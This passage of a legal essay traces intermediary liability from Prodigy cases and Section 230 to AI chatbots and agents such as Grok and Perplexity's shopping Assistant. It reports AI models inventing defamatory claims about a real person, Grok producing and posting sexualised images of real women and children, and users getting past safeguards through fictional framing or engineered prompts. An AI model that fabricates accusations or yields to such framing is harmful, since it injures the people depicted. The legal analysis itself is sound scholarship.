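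In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Ain of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, ruled that Prodigy was a publisher. He agreed with *Cubby* that bulletin boards should generally be treated like libraries or bookshops. But Prodigy had made a "conscious choice" to gain the benefits of editorial control, and he thought it should accept the liability that came with them. Prodigy warned that such a ruling would lead every network to give up control of its boards. Ain answered that customers who wanted a family service would presumably pay enough to cover the extra risk.

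The objection to this ruling is that it penalised Prodigy for trying to moderate, since an otherwise identical service that let every insult and libel stand would have been safe. New York's higher courts rejected Ain's reasoning a few years later and applied *Anderson* to Prodigy in a case about a teenage Boy Scout.

In September 1994 an impostor opened Prodigy accounts in the name of Alexander Lunney, who was 15. The impostor sent a scoutmaster an obscene, threatening e-mail and posted two vulgar messages on a bulletin board. Prodigy closed the accounts and apologised to Lunney, who sued it for defamation and negligence. The New York Appellate Division dismissed the suit in *Lunney v. Prodigy Servs. Co.* (1998). Justice Bracken found no evidence that a person at Prodigy had approved any of the messages. He did not count Prodigy's filter for banned words as editorial control, since editing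 takes judgment and "no computer program has such a capacity". That reasoning was fair for a list of banned words in 1998, but a company that now uses a language model to screen messages could not rely on it.

Bracken's stronger argument was that publication must be judged message by message. He read *Anderson* to mean that a company publishes only the messages it helps to transmit, so removing a few vulgarities from some messages does not make it responsible for the millions it never touched. Ain had looked instead at Prodigy's policies as a whole. Bracken also thought it unfair to punish Prodigy for doing badly something it had no legal duty to do, and he noted that in January 1994, before the messages about Lunney, Prodigy had given up the editorial efforts described in Ain's ruling.

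The New York Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in *Lunney v. Prodigy Servs. Co.* (1999). Judge Rosenblatt quoted Witmer's three conditions and held that Prodigy was "merely a conduit" for the e-mail, because nobody wants or expects such a company to supervise its subscribers' correspondence. He added that even if Prodigy had been a publisher, it would have had the carriers' privilege. He was more careful about bulletin boards, whose operators can know much more about what appears on them. Prodigy reserved the right to screen the boards but did not normally do so, and he held that some screening did not make it a publisher of the messages about Lunney. He left open whether a more active operator might be a publisher.

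Fried had called the Appellate Division's comparison with telephone and telegraph companies flawed, and the facts give his view some support. Prodigy had closed the false accounts on its own initiative, within two days of their opening, because of what the impostor wrote. New York Telephone could not have done that to Jackson. Prodigy passed the test because it had not used its control over the messages in dispute, though it could have done so at any time.

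### Section 230

Congress had already responded to *Stratton Oakmont* before *Lunney* was decided. Ain had noted that a pending bill might override his decision, and the bill became law in February 1996. *Stratton Oakmont* is named in the official report on the bill as a decision that Congress meant to overrule. Chief Judge Kozinski explained in the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008) that Congress wanted to spare online services the "grim choice" they faced under Ain's ruling, between taking responsibility for every message and deleting none.

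*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* bars courts from treating any provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". The term "interactive computer service" covers most websites. The statute also protects services that remove material in good faith because they consider it obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. It does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, but it overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

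Courts have read the main clause broadly. Holmes, in *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, singles out *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) as especially influential. In that case a federal appeals court barred lawsuits over a publisher's traditional decisions, such as whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. In *Lunney*, Prodigy argued that this reading freed an online service from liability even after notice, and Rosenblatt declined to decide whether Prodigy was right. If it was, the statute protects an online service more than the law protected telegraph companies or protects a bookshop, which can be liable once it has reason to know of a libel. The person who wrote the libel remains liable.

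This protection covers only information provided by "another" information content provider. The statute defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. A sentence can therefore have more than one provider, and a company that helped to create or develop it cannot use Section 230 as a defence. "Development" is hard to interpret, because almost anything a website does with a user's words might count.

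### Material contribution

Lawyers usually cite Kozinski's definition of "development". Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people who needed one, and had about 150,000 active listings. New subscribers had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and choose from menus what they would accept in a roommate. The site turned the answers into a profile page and used them to filter searches and e-mail alerts. Two fair housing groups sued, alleging housing discrimination.

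The Ninth Circuit considered each part of the site separately. Roommates.com had written the questions, so it was their provider. Subscribers had chosen the answers, but they had to pick from the site's own options or go elsewhere, which made the site at least a co-developer of the profiles. Roommates.com argued that each profile appeared only when the subscriber pressed the last button. Kozinski replied that a cinema projectionist also presses the last button, but that doesn't make him the film's sole producer. The site also had no immunity for searches that used the answers to hide listings from people.

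A fourth part of the site was an empty box headed "Additional Comments". Some subscribers wrote openly racist preferences there, but the court held that Section 230 protected the site because it had published the comments as written and had not suggested what they should contain.

Kozinski's rule was that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". A search engine that finds results for "white roommate" does not, because it is a neutral tool. An editor who corrects the spelling of a user's post keeps the immunity, and the model made similar corrections to the letter about Ellen Marsh in request A. But an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork" loses the immunity, because he has made the message libellous himself. Kozinski wanted judges to decide close cases in favour of immunity,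 so that websites would not "face death by ten thousand duck-bites".

Judge McKeown and two colleagues dissented from the part about profiles and searches. She objected that the majority had confused whether the site had broken the housing law with whether it was immune from a claim that it had. Sorting and searching other people's information, she wrote, was the core of what Congress had protected. Her first objection gained some force in 2012. According to *Roommates.com Isn't Dealing in Illegal Content* (2012), on Eric Goldman's blog, the Ninth Circuit held, in another opinion by Kozinski, that the site had not broken the housing laws because they do not cover people who share a home. The site had therefore lost its immunity for contributing to conduct that was not illegal. The test for immunity survived because courts apply it to what a plaintiff alleges.

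### Gambling lines and official notice

A company can share responsibility for a wrong without publishing anything, if it helps someone while knowing what he is doing. This is called knowing participation, and a company can be liable for it even if it passes Witmer's test. The rules vary considerably in what the company must know and do.

Congress made one such rule for telephone lines in 1961. Bookmakers depended on rapid news of race results, which let gamblers bet on the next race. Under section 1084(d) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2011), a carrier must cut off a line after a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that someone is using the line, or will use it, to send or receive gambling information illegally. The carrier must first give the subscriber reasonable notice. Nobody can recover damages from the carrier for complying, and the subscriber can ask a court to keep or restore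 the service. The agency's written notice counts as the carrier's knowledge, and the carrier does not have to investigate or decide whether the customer is guilty.

This rule led to a case involving almost the same equipment as Anderson's. From 1956, Telephone News System ran a Chicago service that played recorded horse racing information to anyone who dialled its number. On April 25, 1962, the Justice Department wrote to Illinois Bell, which told the service two days later that it would disconnect the lines on May 5. The service sued the day before the deadline and won a temporary order that kept the lines open while the court considered the case. In *Telephone News System, Inc. v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (1963), Judge Hoffman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected the argument that "gambling information" was unconstitutionally vague. He also said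 that the side defending a disconnection had to prove that the customer had used the line illegally.

Bishop Anderson's complaint had no such legal effect, although the company's managers had listened to the recording themselves. Section 1084(d) avoids the difficulties that troubled Witmer because a public agency makes the accusation, a judge can review it, and the carrier is protected from a lawsuit by the customer it cuts off. But the rule doesn't help someone whose only evidence is his own letter.

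### Standing back and watching

In January 2017 a gunman from the terrorist group ISIS attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one of the dead sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a U.S. anti-terrorism law for aiding and abetting the attack. ISIS had used the companies' platforms for years to recruit and raise money, and the relatives said the companies knew this and did too little to stop it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It based its decision on the meaning of aiding and abetting, not on Section 230.

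The statute covered "knowing" and "substantial" assistance. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023), the Court weighed the two together, so that weaker evidence of one called for stronger evidence of the other. It also required an "affirmative act" intended to help bring the offence about. The companies had provided the same service to ISIS as to everyone else. The relatives argued that recommendation algorithms had gone further, by bringing ISIS videos to people who might like them. But according to Akerman, another law firm, the Court found that the companies had at most "stood back and watched" once the platforms and algorithms were running.

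The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the Court as "leery" of liability for "mere passive nonfeasance", meaning a failure to act. To win on that basis alone, the relatives would have needed strong evidence of both assistance and guilty knowledge. Their evidence linked the companies to ISIS in general but barely to the nightclub attack. So a company's knowledge that some of its users are terrorists does not make it an accomplice in what they do. The Court left some room for liability when a company helps more directly or knows more about the particular crime.

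### Cox v. Sony

Copyright is harder for carriers, because Section 230 does not cover it and the notices they receive can be very specific. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices identifying connections used to share songs illegally. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with warnings. Over those two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was liable, because it had kept serving customers it knew were infringing to keep collecting their fees.

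The Supreme Court reversed that decision on March 25, 2026. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that for over fifty years the federal appeals courts had held a company liable if it knew of an infringement and contributed materially to it. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, required intent that customers use the service to infringe, and allowed only two ways of proving it. A company may have induced the infringement, for instance by advertising its software as a tool for copying music, or it may have sold a service "tailored to" infringement, meaning one with no other substantial or commercially significant use. Even specific knowledge of infringement does not count as intent. Cox was not liable because it had discouraged infringement and sold ordinary internet access.

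Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting, the theory in *Taamneh*, which Thomas had discarded. Under that theory, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge, when a company is substantially certain that a wrong will follow from its act and goes ahead anyway. She thought Cox did not know enough for that. After three notices about a family home, it would know that someone would probably use the connection to infringe again, but not whether that person was a parent, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. It knew even less about who was using the connection in a university residence or a hospital. Her reasoning would not protect a provider that could see what each person was doing.

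Ochoa prefers Sotomayor's approach. He objects that Thomas applied to a service a rule the Court had made for a product, the Sony Betamax video recorder. Sony had no further dealings with buyers after the sale and no way of knowing which of them would infringe, whereas an internet provider deals with its customers every month and can stop serving them. Gabrielli had similarly treated a telephone line like a typewriter. But New York Telephone's terms did not let it disconnect Jackson, while Cox could disconnect its infringers and occasionally did.

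Thomas's opinion leaves some stricter rules in place. Websites that host copyrighted material can rely on a statutory protection only if they remove it promptly after notice. In trademark law, a supplier is still liable if it continues to supply someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing, though Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to challenge that rule. A company can also be vicariously liable, even without knowing of the infringement, if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and profits directly from it. Cox had defeated this claim in the Fourth Circuit because its subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed.

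## The case that the user speaks through the model

Courts excused telegraph and telephone companies from liability for messages mainly because the customers had supplied the words. People who would extend that excuse to AI developers argue that a chatbot's user also supplies the words, or at least everything that matters about them. A model produces nothing until someone types a request. The user picks the subject and purpose, can reject an answer and ask for another, and decides whether to keep the result private or publish it. Usually nobody at the developer learns that the exchange took place.

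### The typewriter and the camera

Judge Gabrielli's comparison with a leased IBM typewriter extends easily to newer machines. A word processor corrects spelling, suggests synonyms and finishes sentences, but its maker is not a co-author of the letters people write with it. A camera does nearly all the work of making a picture, yet the picture is the photographer's. On this argument, the speaker is the person who chooses what to make and who sees it, even if a machine does most of the work, and a chatbot's user makes both choices.

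Users also know things that developers don't. In request A, the user is the only person in the exchange who might know whether Ellen Marsh took the school's money, and could have prevented the harm simply by not writing the letter.

Scale is another problem, and it also worried Judge Magruder in *O'Brien*. Chatbots answer billions of requests, and no staff could read the answers first. Software could, but it couldn't tell from the letter about Marsh whether she is a thief. A developer that had to pay for every bad answer might train its model to refuse anything about a real person's conduct, and honest users would lose the service along with the liars. The journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown warns in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) that some companies, especially small ones, would judge the legal risk too great and withhold useful tools.

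The camera comparison is incomplete, though. A photograph gets its details from a scene the photographer chose, but the user in request C never mentioned forged invoices, so the model did not get them from the user. A typist can type the same letter on any typewriter, whereas a user who sends request C to a different model gets a different sum and trial date, or perhaps a refusal.

### Does Section 230 cover a chatbot?

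In American law, the argument is usually a claim about Section 230, which protects an online service only for information that "another" provider supplied. To get that protection, a developer has to show that its model's answer came from someone else, either the user or the people who wrote the training text.

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at a technology trade group, argued for this view in 2023, reasoning that ChatGPT produces nothing without a user's prompt and works much like a search engine or autocomplete. The law professor Derek Bambauer and the computer scientist Mihai Surdeanu reached a similar conclusion that year in *Authorbots*. They thought Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act would protect companies offering such tools in many cases, and that users ran more legal risk than people realised.

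A 2016 decision of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, gives this view some support. A man searched for his own name, and Google's preview of one result ran it together with the words "indecency with a child", which belonged to the neighbouring case in a list of court decisions. The court held that Section 230 protected Google because automatically trimming other people's text is a form of ordinary editing. The preview was misleading in much the way a chatbot's answer can be, but every word came from a document that someone else had written. A chatbot can claim that Ellen Marsh went to prison even if no document contains that claim.

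Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this difficulty in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a companion case to *Taamneh*. He observed that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond selecting or digesting what others have written, and suggested that Section 230 would not protect such output. Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who co-wrote the statute, agrees. Nolan Brown reports that Cox said in 2023 that the statute protects a company only if it did not help create the content, and that when someone challenges ChatGPT's own content as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Senator Ron Wyden, his co-author, has taken the same position.

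Defenders of this view reply that Gorsuch was thinking aloud at a hearing, and that the Court disposed of that case without interpreting Section 230. They add that judges apply the words Congress enacted in 1996, whatever its drafters said about them 27 years later. Bambauer and Surdeanu knew that the drafters disagreed with them. Under the statute, the question is who was responsible for creating or developing the information, and under Kozinski's test in *Roommates.com*, that depends on who contributed materially to what makes it unlawful. If a model turns a user's libelous accusation into verse, the user contributed the libel even though the model wrote the poem.

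This reply works only when the user supplied the unlawful content, and Miers herself no longer defends the broader claim. Now a law professor at the University of Akron, she says that chatbots generate speech expressing "the developers' own editorial framing", which makes developers at least partial creators, so the statute does not protect them. She still thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards, and she expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity.

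A developer might also seek immunity by treating the chatbot itself as the other provider. Nolan Brown raises this possibility and gives Eugene Volokh's answer, that immunity for libellous output would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person". The statute also defines a provider as a person or entity, and a developer that calls its model a mere tool can hardly also call it a separate speaker.

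### What courts have done with the defence

In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal trial judge in the Northern District of California held that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. According to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey of these cases by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the judge found no legal authority for denying a platform protection because it used AI. But X's software only sorted other people's words, so the ruling offers little guidance on text that a chatbot writes.

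Two cases against Meta come closer. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements on Facebook that used his likeness. Meta's software had adjusted how the advertisements looked to get more clicks. The same California court accepted that this could contribute enough to the advertisements' illegality to defeat Meta's Section 230 immunity, and treated the extent of Meta's contribution as a question of fact.

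The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta*, decided in March 2026, had fallen for a "pump-and-dump", a fraud whose organisers talk up a cheap stock and sell their own shares to the people they persuade. AI had allegedly written some of the lies. The advertisers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates text, images and videos to go with an advertiser's message. An advertiser who promises astronomical weekly returns gets more advertisements that make the same promise in other ways. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the ruling, in which Judge Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have come up with the words "without the inspiration from the scammers", but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

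On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a lawsuit over the same kind of fraud. The plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and he held that Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers alone had chosen the content. Crowell & Moring use the old comparison with a pipe, whose owner is not responsible for the water that flows through it. Meta had at most decided where the advertisements went in *Suddeth*, whereas in *Bouck*, if the allegations were true, it had contributed to their content.

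The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway. A federal statute bars certain state-law claims over false statements that lead people to buy securities, and in June Meta argued that it now barred this lawsuit. If Meta had helped to create the advertisements, the plaintiffs were suing over Meta's own false statements about a stock. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case, and in July another judge of the court dismissed two similar lawsuits on the same ground. The March ruling still stands as an opinion on what Section 230 means. But it decided whether the case could proceed, a stage at which a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and no trial will now test them. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes the two lawyers' view that judges are growing reluctant, at least at that early stage, to apply Section 230 where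 an AI tool allegedly contributed to the unlawful content.

None of these cases involved a chatbot answering a question, so the older test from *Anderson* is still useful for judging how far the user's role excuses the developer.

### The three requests under *Anderson*

Under Justice Witmer's test, a mere conduit has no part in preparing a message, controlling its communication or taking responsibility for it.

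Request A does well on all of these. The user had written the whole letter, including the accusation, before the model received it. The model helped prepare it only by correcting two verbs and a comma. The model returns the letter to the user, and the developer has no part in where it goes next. Correcting a letter's grammar also doesn't amount to taking responsibility for it.

The difficulty in A is the developer's discretion. New York Telephone had to carry Jackson's recordings, whereas a model processes every request and its training inclines it to refuse some, so the developer arguably exercises some control whenever the model complies. The developer's best answer is *Lunney*, in which Prodigy screened some messages without becoming the publisher of those it let through. That answer is probably sufficient if the model only corrected a comma. If the user had asked for a more convincing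 letter and the model had added a witness, it would not be sufficient, because the developer would be in a position like Meta's in *Bouck*.

The conduit view fails in request B because the developer's model composed the whole accusation. The developer's service also delivered it to the parent. A warning that answers may contain mistakes might show that the developer declined responsibility, but Witmer excused a company that had done none of the three things, and this developer has done two. The model learned to write from other people's text, but it wasn't passing on their accusation, since none of them wrote that Marsh was an embezzler.

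Treating the user as the speaker also leads to absurd results. The parent would have accused Marsh of a crime by asking who she was, and Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself, would have accused himself of murdering his sons. The model isn't a conduit in request B, because nobody sent a message for it to carry.

The test gives a mixed result for Request C. Any publication to a third person will be the user's act, so on communication the developer looks like IBM. But the model invented the details that would make the story believable, so on preparation the developer looks like a ghostwriter. Goldman, in a paper that Nolan Brown cites, thinks the law may end up treating the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", a status without clear precedent. Miers's point about safeguards also matters here, because a user who tricks a model into writing the story,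 perhaps by pretending that Marsh is a character in a novel, has a stronger claim to be its only author than one who asked openly and got it.

### Grok and the pen

Companies under pressure have made the argument most bluntly. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok made and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, and gives separate estimates by the *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

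As Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) recounts, one post on X defended Grok by saying that a pen doesn't decide what gets written. Musk replied that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would suffer "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's safety account repeated the line, and new terms of service from January 15 made users responsible for the AI content they create. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) criticised the company for offering no apology for how Grok worked. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.)

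In July xAI went further and sued a user. This is apparently the first case that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output, according to Stanciuc's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). xAI says the defendant, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors, engineered prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. It is seeking damages and, under a clause in its terms, wants him to pay for the lawsuits that his alleged victims have brought against xAI. In its complaint, xAI calls Grok a tool and cites its enforcement record of 52,222 suspended accounts and at least 244 arrests in 2026, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI has also pointed to a user's breach of its terms.

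xAI is plainly right that someone who asks for sexual images of a child is guilty, whatever Grok did. The comparison with uploading is weaker. A person who uploads an illegal image already has one, but these users uploaded ordinary photographs, and Grok supplied the part that made the result abusive. Grok resembles Kozinski's editor who deletes the word "not", except that the user asked for the change. Grok's own account then posted many of the images in public, which a pen cannot do, so users on X lacked even the control over communication that the user has in request C.

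The company also showed that it could change what Grok produced. On January 14 X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, though The Washington Times (2026) noted reports that such edits still worked. Miers's argument implies that a safeguard helps xAI's case if users have to trick Grok to get past it. Critics say the safeguards were weak and the company encouraged the trend. Techdirt reports that Musk asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini and called it "perfect", and cites a lawsuit alleging that one abuser picked Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. In November 2026 two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies, alleging that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*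 (2026). If they can prove that, the typewriter comparison doesn't help xAI, because a typewriter doesn't favor any particular message.

### When the model acts

Models now carry out tasks as well as write, and it can be easier to ask a court who did something than who said it. Perplexity, an AI company, sells a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity let users send the Assistant there anyway and declined to have it identify itself in a way that would let Amazon block it.

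Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. She held that an account holder's permission did not override Amazon's refusal.

The Ninth Circuit appeal depended on who had entered Amazon's computers. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in, and said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Perplexity's analogy was Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop.

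On August 4, 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the order, holding that the user was the one who gained access, with the Assistant's help. The court reasoned that "whoever" means a person, while the Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. It also reasoned that access means entering a computer system, and Perplexity's machines never entered Amazon's. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the Assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges also worried that under Amazon's reading, ordinary shoppers could be criminally liable as accomplices to Perplexity's intrusion. They credited EFF with the clearest account of the system. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla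 joined, supported Perplexity, and EFF says it told the court that users were the ones accessing Amazon's servers.

An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), had gone the other way. The court held Power liable for accessing Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had given permission. The judges in the Amazon case distinguished it because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, and because the earlier court had assumed, without much discussion, that Power was the one gaining access.

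This ruling is the strongest judicial support for the view that the user acts through the model, but it is narrow. The court wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, or might itself be the one gaining access if it controlled the Assistant more closely. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) concludes that the result depended on how Perplexity had built its product. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacted a shop directly from its developer's servers. In September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

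The court's test of whose computer sent the request seems a poor long-term rule, since OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already works on its own virtual computer. Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, would ask instead whose errand the agent was running. An agent doing what its user asked would share the user's right of entry, unless the provider used the visit for its own purposes. This test carries over to speech better than the court's does. In request C, the user asked for a libellous story, so writing one was the user's errand. The parent in request B asked the model to find out who Marsh was, and inventing a prison sentence was no part of that.

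Copyright judges have dealt with a related problem for years. In his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Goldman cites *Cablevision*, which held that customers of a remote video recording service made the copies because they pressed the button. The law blog internetcases draws a limit from the Supreme Court's 2014 decision against Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television. If a company builds a system specifically to produce the unlawful result, it can count as the actor even though a customer pressed the button first. The blog places Perplexity's general-purpose Assistant within that limit, but an image generator with a mode built for nudity would exceed it.

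Treating the user as the actor also exposes the user to liability. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* observes that the ruling shifts liability without removing it, and that a website that wants to keep agents out now knows whom to pursue. The court noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service for users. Those terms let Amazon close the accounts of customers who send in unauthorised agents, but Wu found no indication in the record that it had closed the account of anyone using the Assistant.

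## The case that the developer speaks through the model

Before a user types a request, the developer has made most of the decisions about what kind of answer the user will get. It has chosen the text the model learned from, paid people to reward some answers over others, and written standing instructions. On the developer-speech view, these are editorial decisions, so the answer is the developer's speech. Under American law, that would limit the government's power to control the answers, but the developer would also lose any protection under Section 230.

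### Training as editing

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) compare an AI company trying to produce the most reliable answers with a newspaper publisher trying to produce the most reliable reporting. The publisher hires reporters and sets office procedures, while the company selects training data, writes algorithms and tunes the model with human feedback. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson see no reason why this difference in method alone should change the law.

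The idea that developers speak through their models predates ChatGPT. In 2019, the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argued that the distance between a bot's creator and the bot's words should not affect how far the First Amendment protects those words. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) quotes them but opposes the idea.

CDT and EFF start their brief in the *Garcia* case with ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA searched the user's message for keywords and applied a rule. If the user mentioned a mother, it asked about other family members, but if the user mentioned a father, it asked about him. Weizenbaum could not predict everything ELIZA would produce, because it often quoted the user, but he wrote the rules, and they reflected his assumptions about families. CDT and EFF think today's developers express themselves in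 much the same way, with more people involved and less predictable results.

Weizenbaum could have traced any of ELIZA's replies back to a rule he had written, but a developer usually can't do that with a trained model, which has no such list of rules.

Some training decisions are plainly about content. CDT and EFF's brief gives the example of a company that tells its reviewers to reward or penalise answers that agree with the scientific consensus on climate change. Other decisions are harder to call expression. The brief also mentions image-classification tools from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which critics say treat pictures of women as more sexual than comparable pictures of men. CDT and EFF attribute this to bias in the training data, and describe even unconscious and mistaken judgments of this kind as "expressive choices".

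If a bias that nobody noticed counts as expression, it is hard to think of a training decision that wouldn't. Volokh and his co-authors admit that their argument "may prove too much" in this way. A corporation also influences its speech when it hires and fires people, or makes business decisions that leave it more money to spend on speech, but they presume that the First Amendment does not protect all of those decisions.

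Barthold (2026) is less troubled by this in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the American think tank TechFreedom. He points out that a model tends to reproduce the range of views in its training text, and that Chinese developers train on data vetted by the Communist Party. Developers also decide which answers to reward and what their models should refuse. He thinks people notice these decisions only when they dislike the results. In early 2024 Google's Gemini image generator produced Asian Vikings, Black Nazis and multicultural Founding Fathers. The public blamed Google, which paused the feature and made changes.

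The Gemini episode shows that Google controlled the system, but it is weaker evidence that Google was expressing an opinion. Google paused the feature because the pictures were inaccurate, and it presumably did not mean to claim that there were Black Nazis. People blamed the company because it had built the system and could fix it. That is a good reason to hold it responsible, whether or not the pictures were its speech.

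### What *Moody* protects

The main legal authority for the editing comparison is a case about social media. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law barred them from removing, demoting or labeling a post because of its viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Texas and held that the platforms' moderation was "not speech".

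In the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), Justice Kagan rejected the view that a platform expresses nothing when it carries most posts and removes some. She relied on earlier cases about people who select and arrange the messages of others. Florida could not make a newspaper print a candidate's reply to its criticism, and Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade include a gay and lesbian group. The organisers had let nearly everyone else march, but their right to turn one group away did not depend on having a clear theme. Kagan applied the same reasoning to Facebook, which carried most of what its users posted but had removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its News Feed in a single quarter of 2021. She distinguished a case in which law schools had to admit military recruiters, because a school that hosts job interviews isn't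 expressing anything.

The Court did not strictly need this reasoning, because it sent both cases back on the ground that the lower courts had not examined everything the two laws covered. Barthold concedes this, but notes that a majority joined the explanation, which was meant to guide the lower courts. He thinks the reasoning extends "cleanly, neatly, nicely" to AI companies, which choose data, training goals and guardrails much as a platform chooses posts.

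The extension works better for a model's general behaviour than for any one sentence. Kagan wrote that individual posts may come from third parties, "but the larger offering is the platform's". Similarly, the parade belonged to its organisers even though they hadn't written every banner. By analogy, a developer could claim its model's pattern of refusals, tone and political slant as its own expression. On this reading, *Moody* would protect a developer against a law requiring its chatbot to be politically neutral, but it wouldn't show that the developer had accused Ellen Marsh of embezzlement in request B.

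The analogy also has a gap, because every banner in the parade had an author among the marchers, while the sentence about Marsh is nobody's if it isn't the developer's.

### Justice Barrett's questions

Justice Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately, partly about algorithms and AI. She thought that if people at a platform decided to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and wrote an algorithm to find and delete them, the First Amendment would protect the removals because the algorithm would be carrying out a human choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply shows users whatever it predicts they will like, which Kagan's opinion had also set aside. She also asked whether a human being has chosen to exclude any particular view when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave a language model to decide what is hateful. She suggested that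 technology might "attenuate the connection" between a platform's actions and its owners' right to decide what to express, but left the question open.

Barthold complains that several judges, including the one in *Garcia*, have since treated Justice Barrett's questions as answers. AEI, an American think tank, objects that her examples were about software that selects or removes other people's posts, while *Garcia* was about a chatbot. That is true, but it's unclear which side it helps. A chatbot's answer has no outside author with a better claim to it than the developer. But a model that writes an answer makes many more decisions than one that only deletes posts, and nobody gave it instructions about most of them.

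A behaviour specification contains rules that resemble both of Barrett's examples. OpenAI's *Model Spec* bars detailed instructions for making chemical weapons. People at OpenAI made that decision, and a model that refuses such a request is carrying it out, like the algorithm that deletes posts about a candidate. OpenAI also wants its model to be helpful and honest, but the model has to work out what that means for each question, which is closer to telling a tool to remove whatever is hateful. So the refusal may be OpenAI's speech even if the same model's ordinary answers are not. *Moody* leaves room for this, since Kagan noted that an organisation can be expressing itself in one of its functions and not in another.

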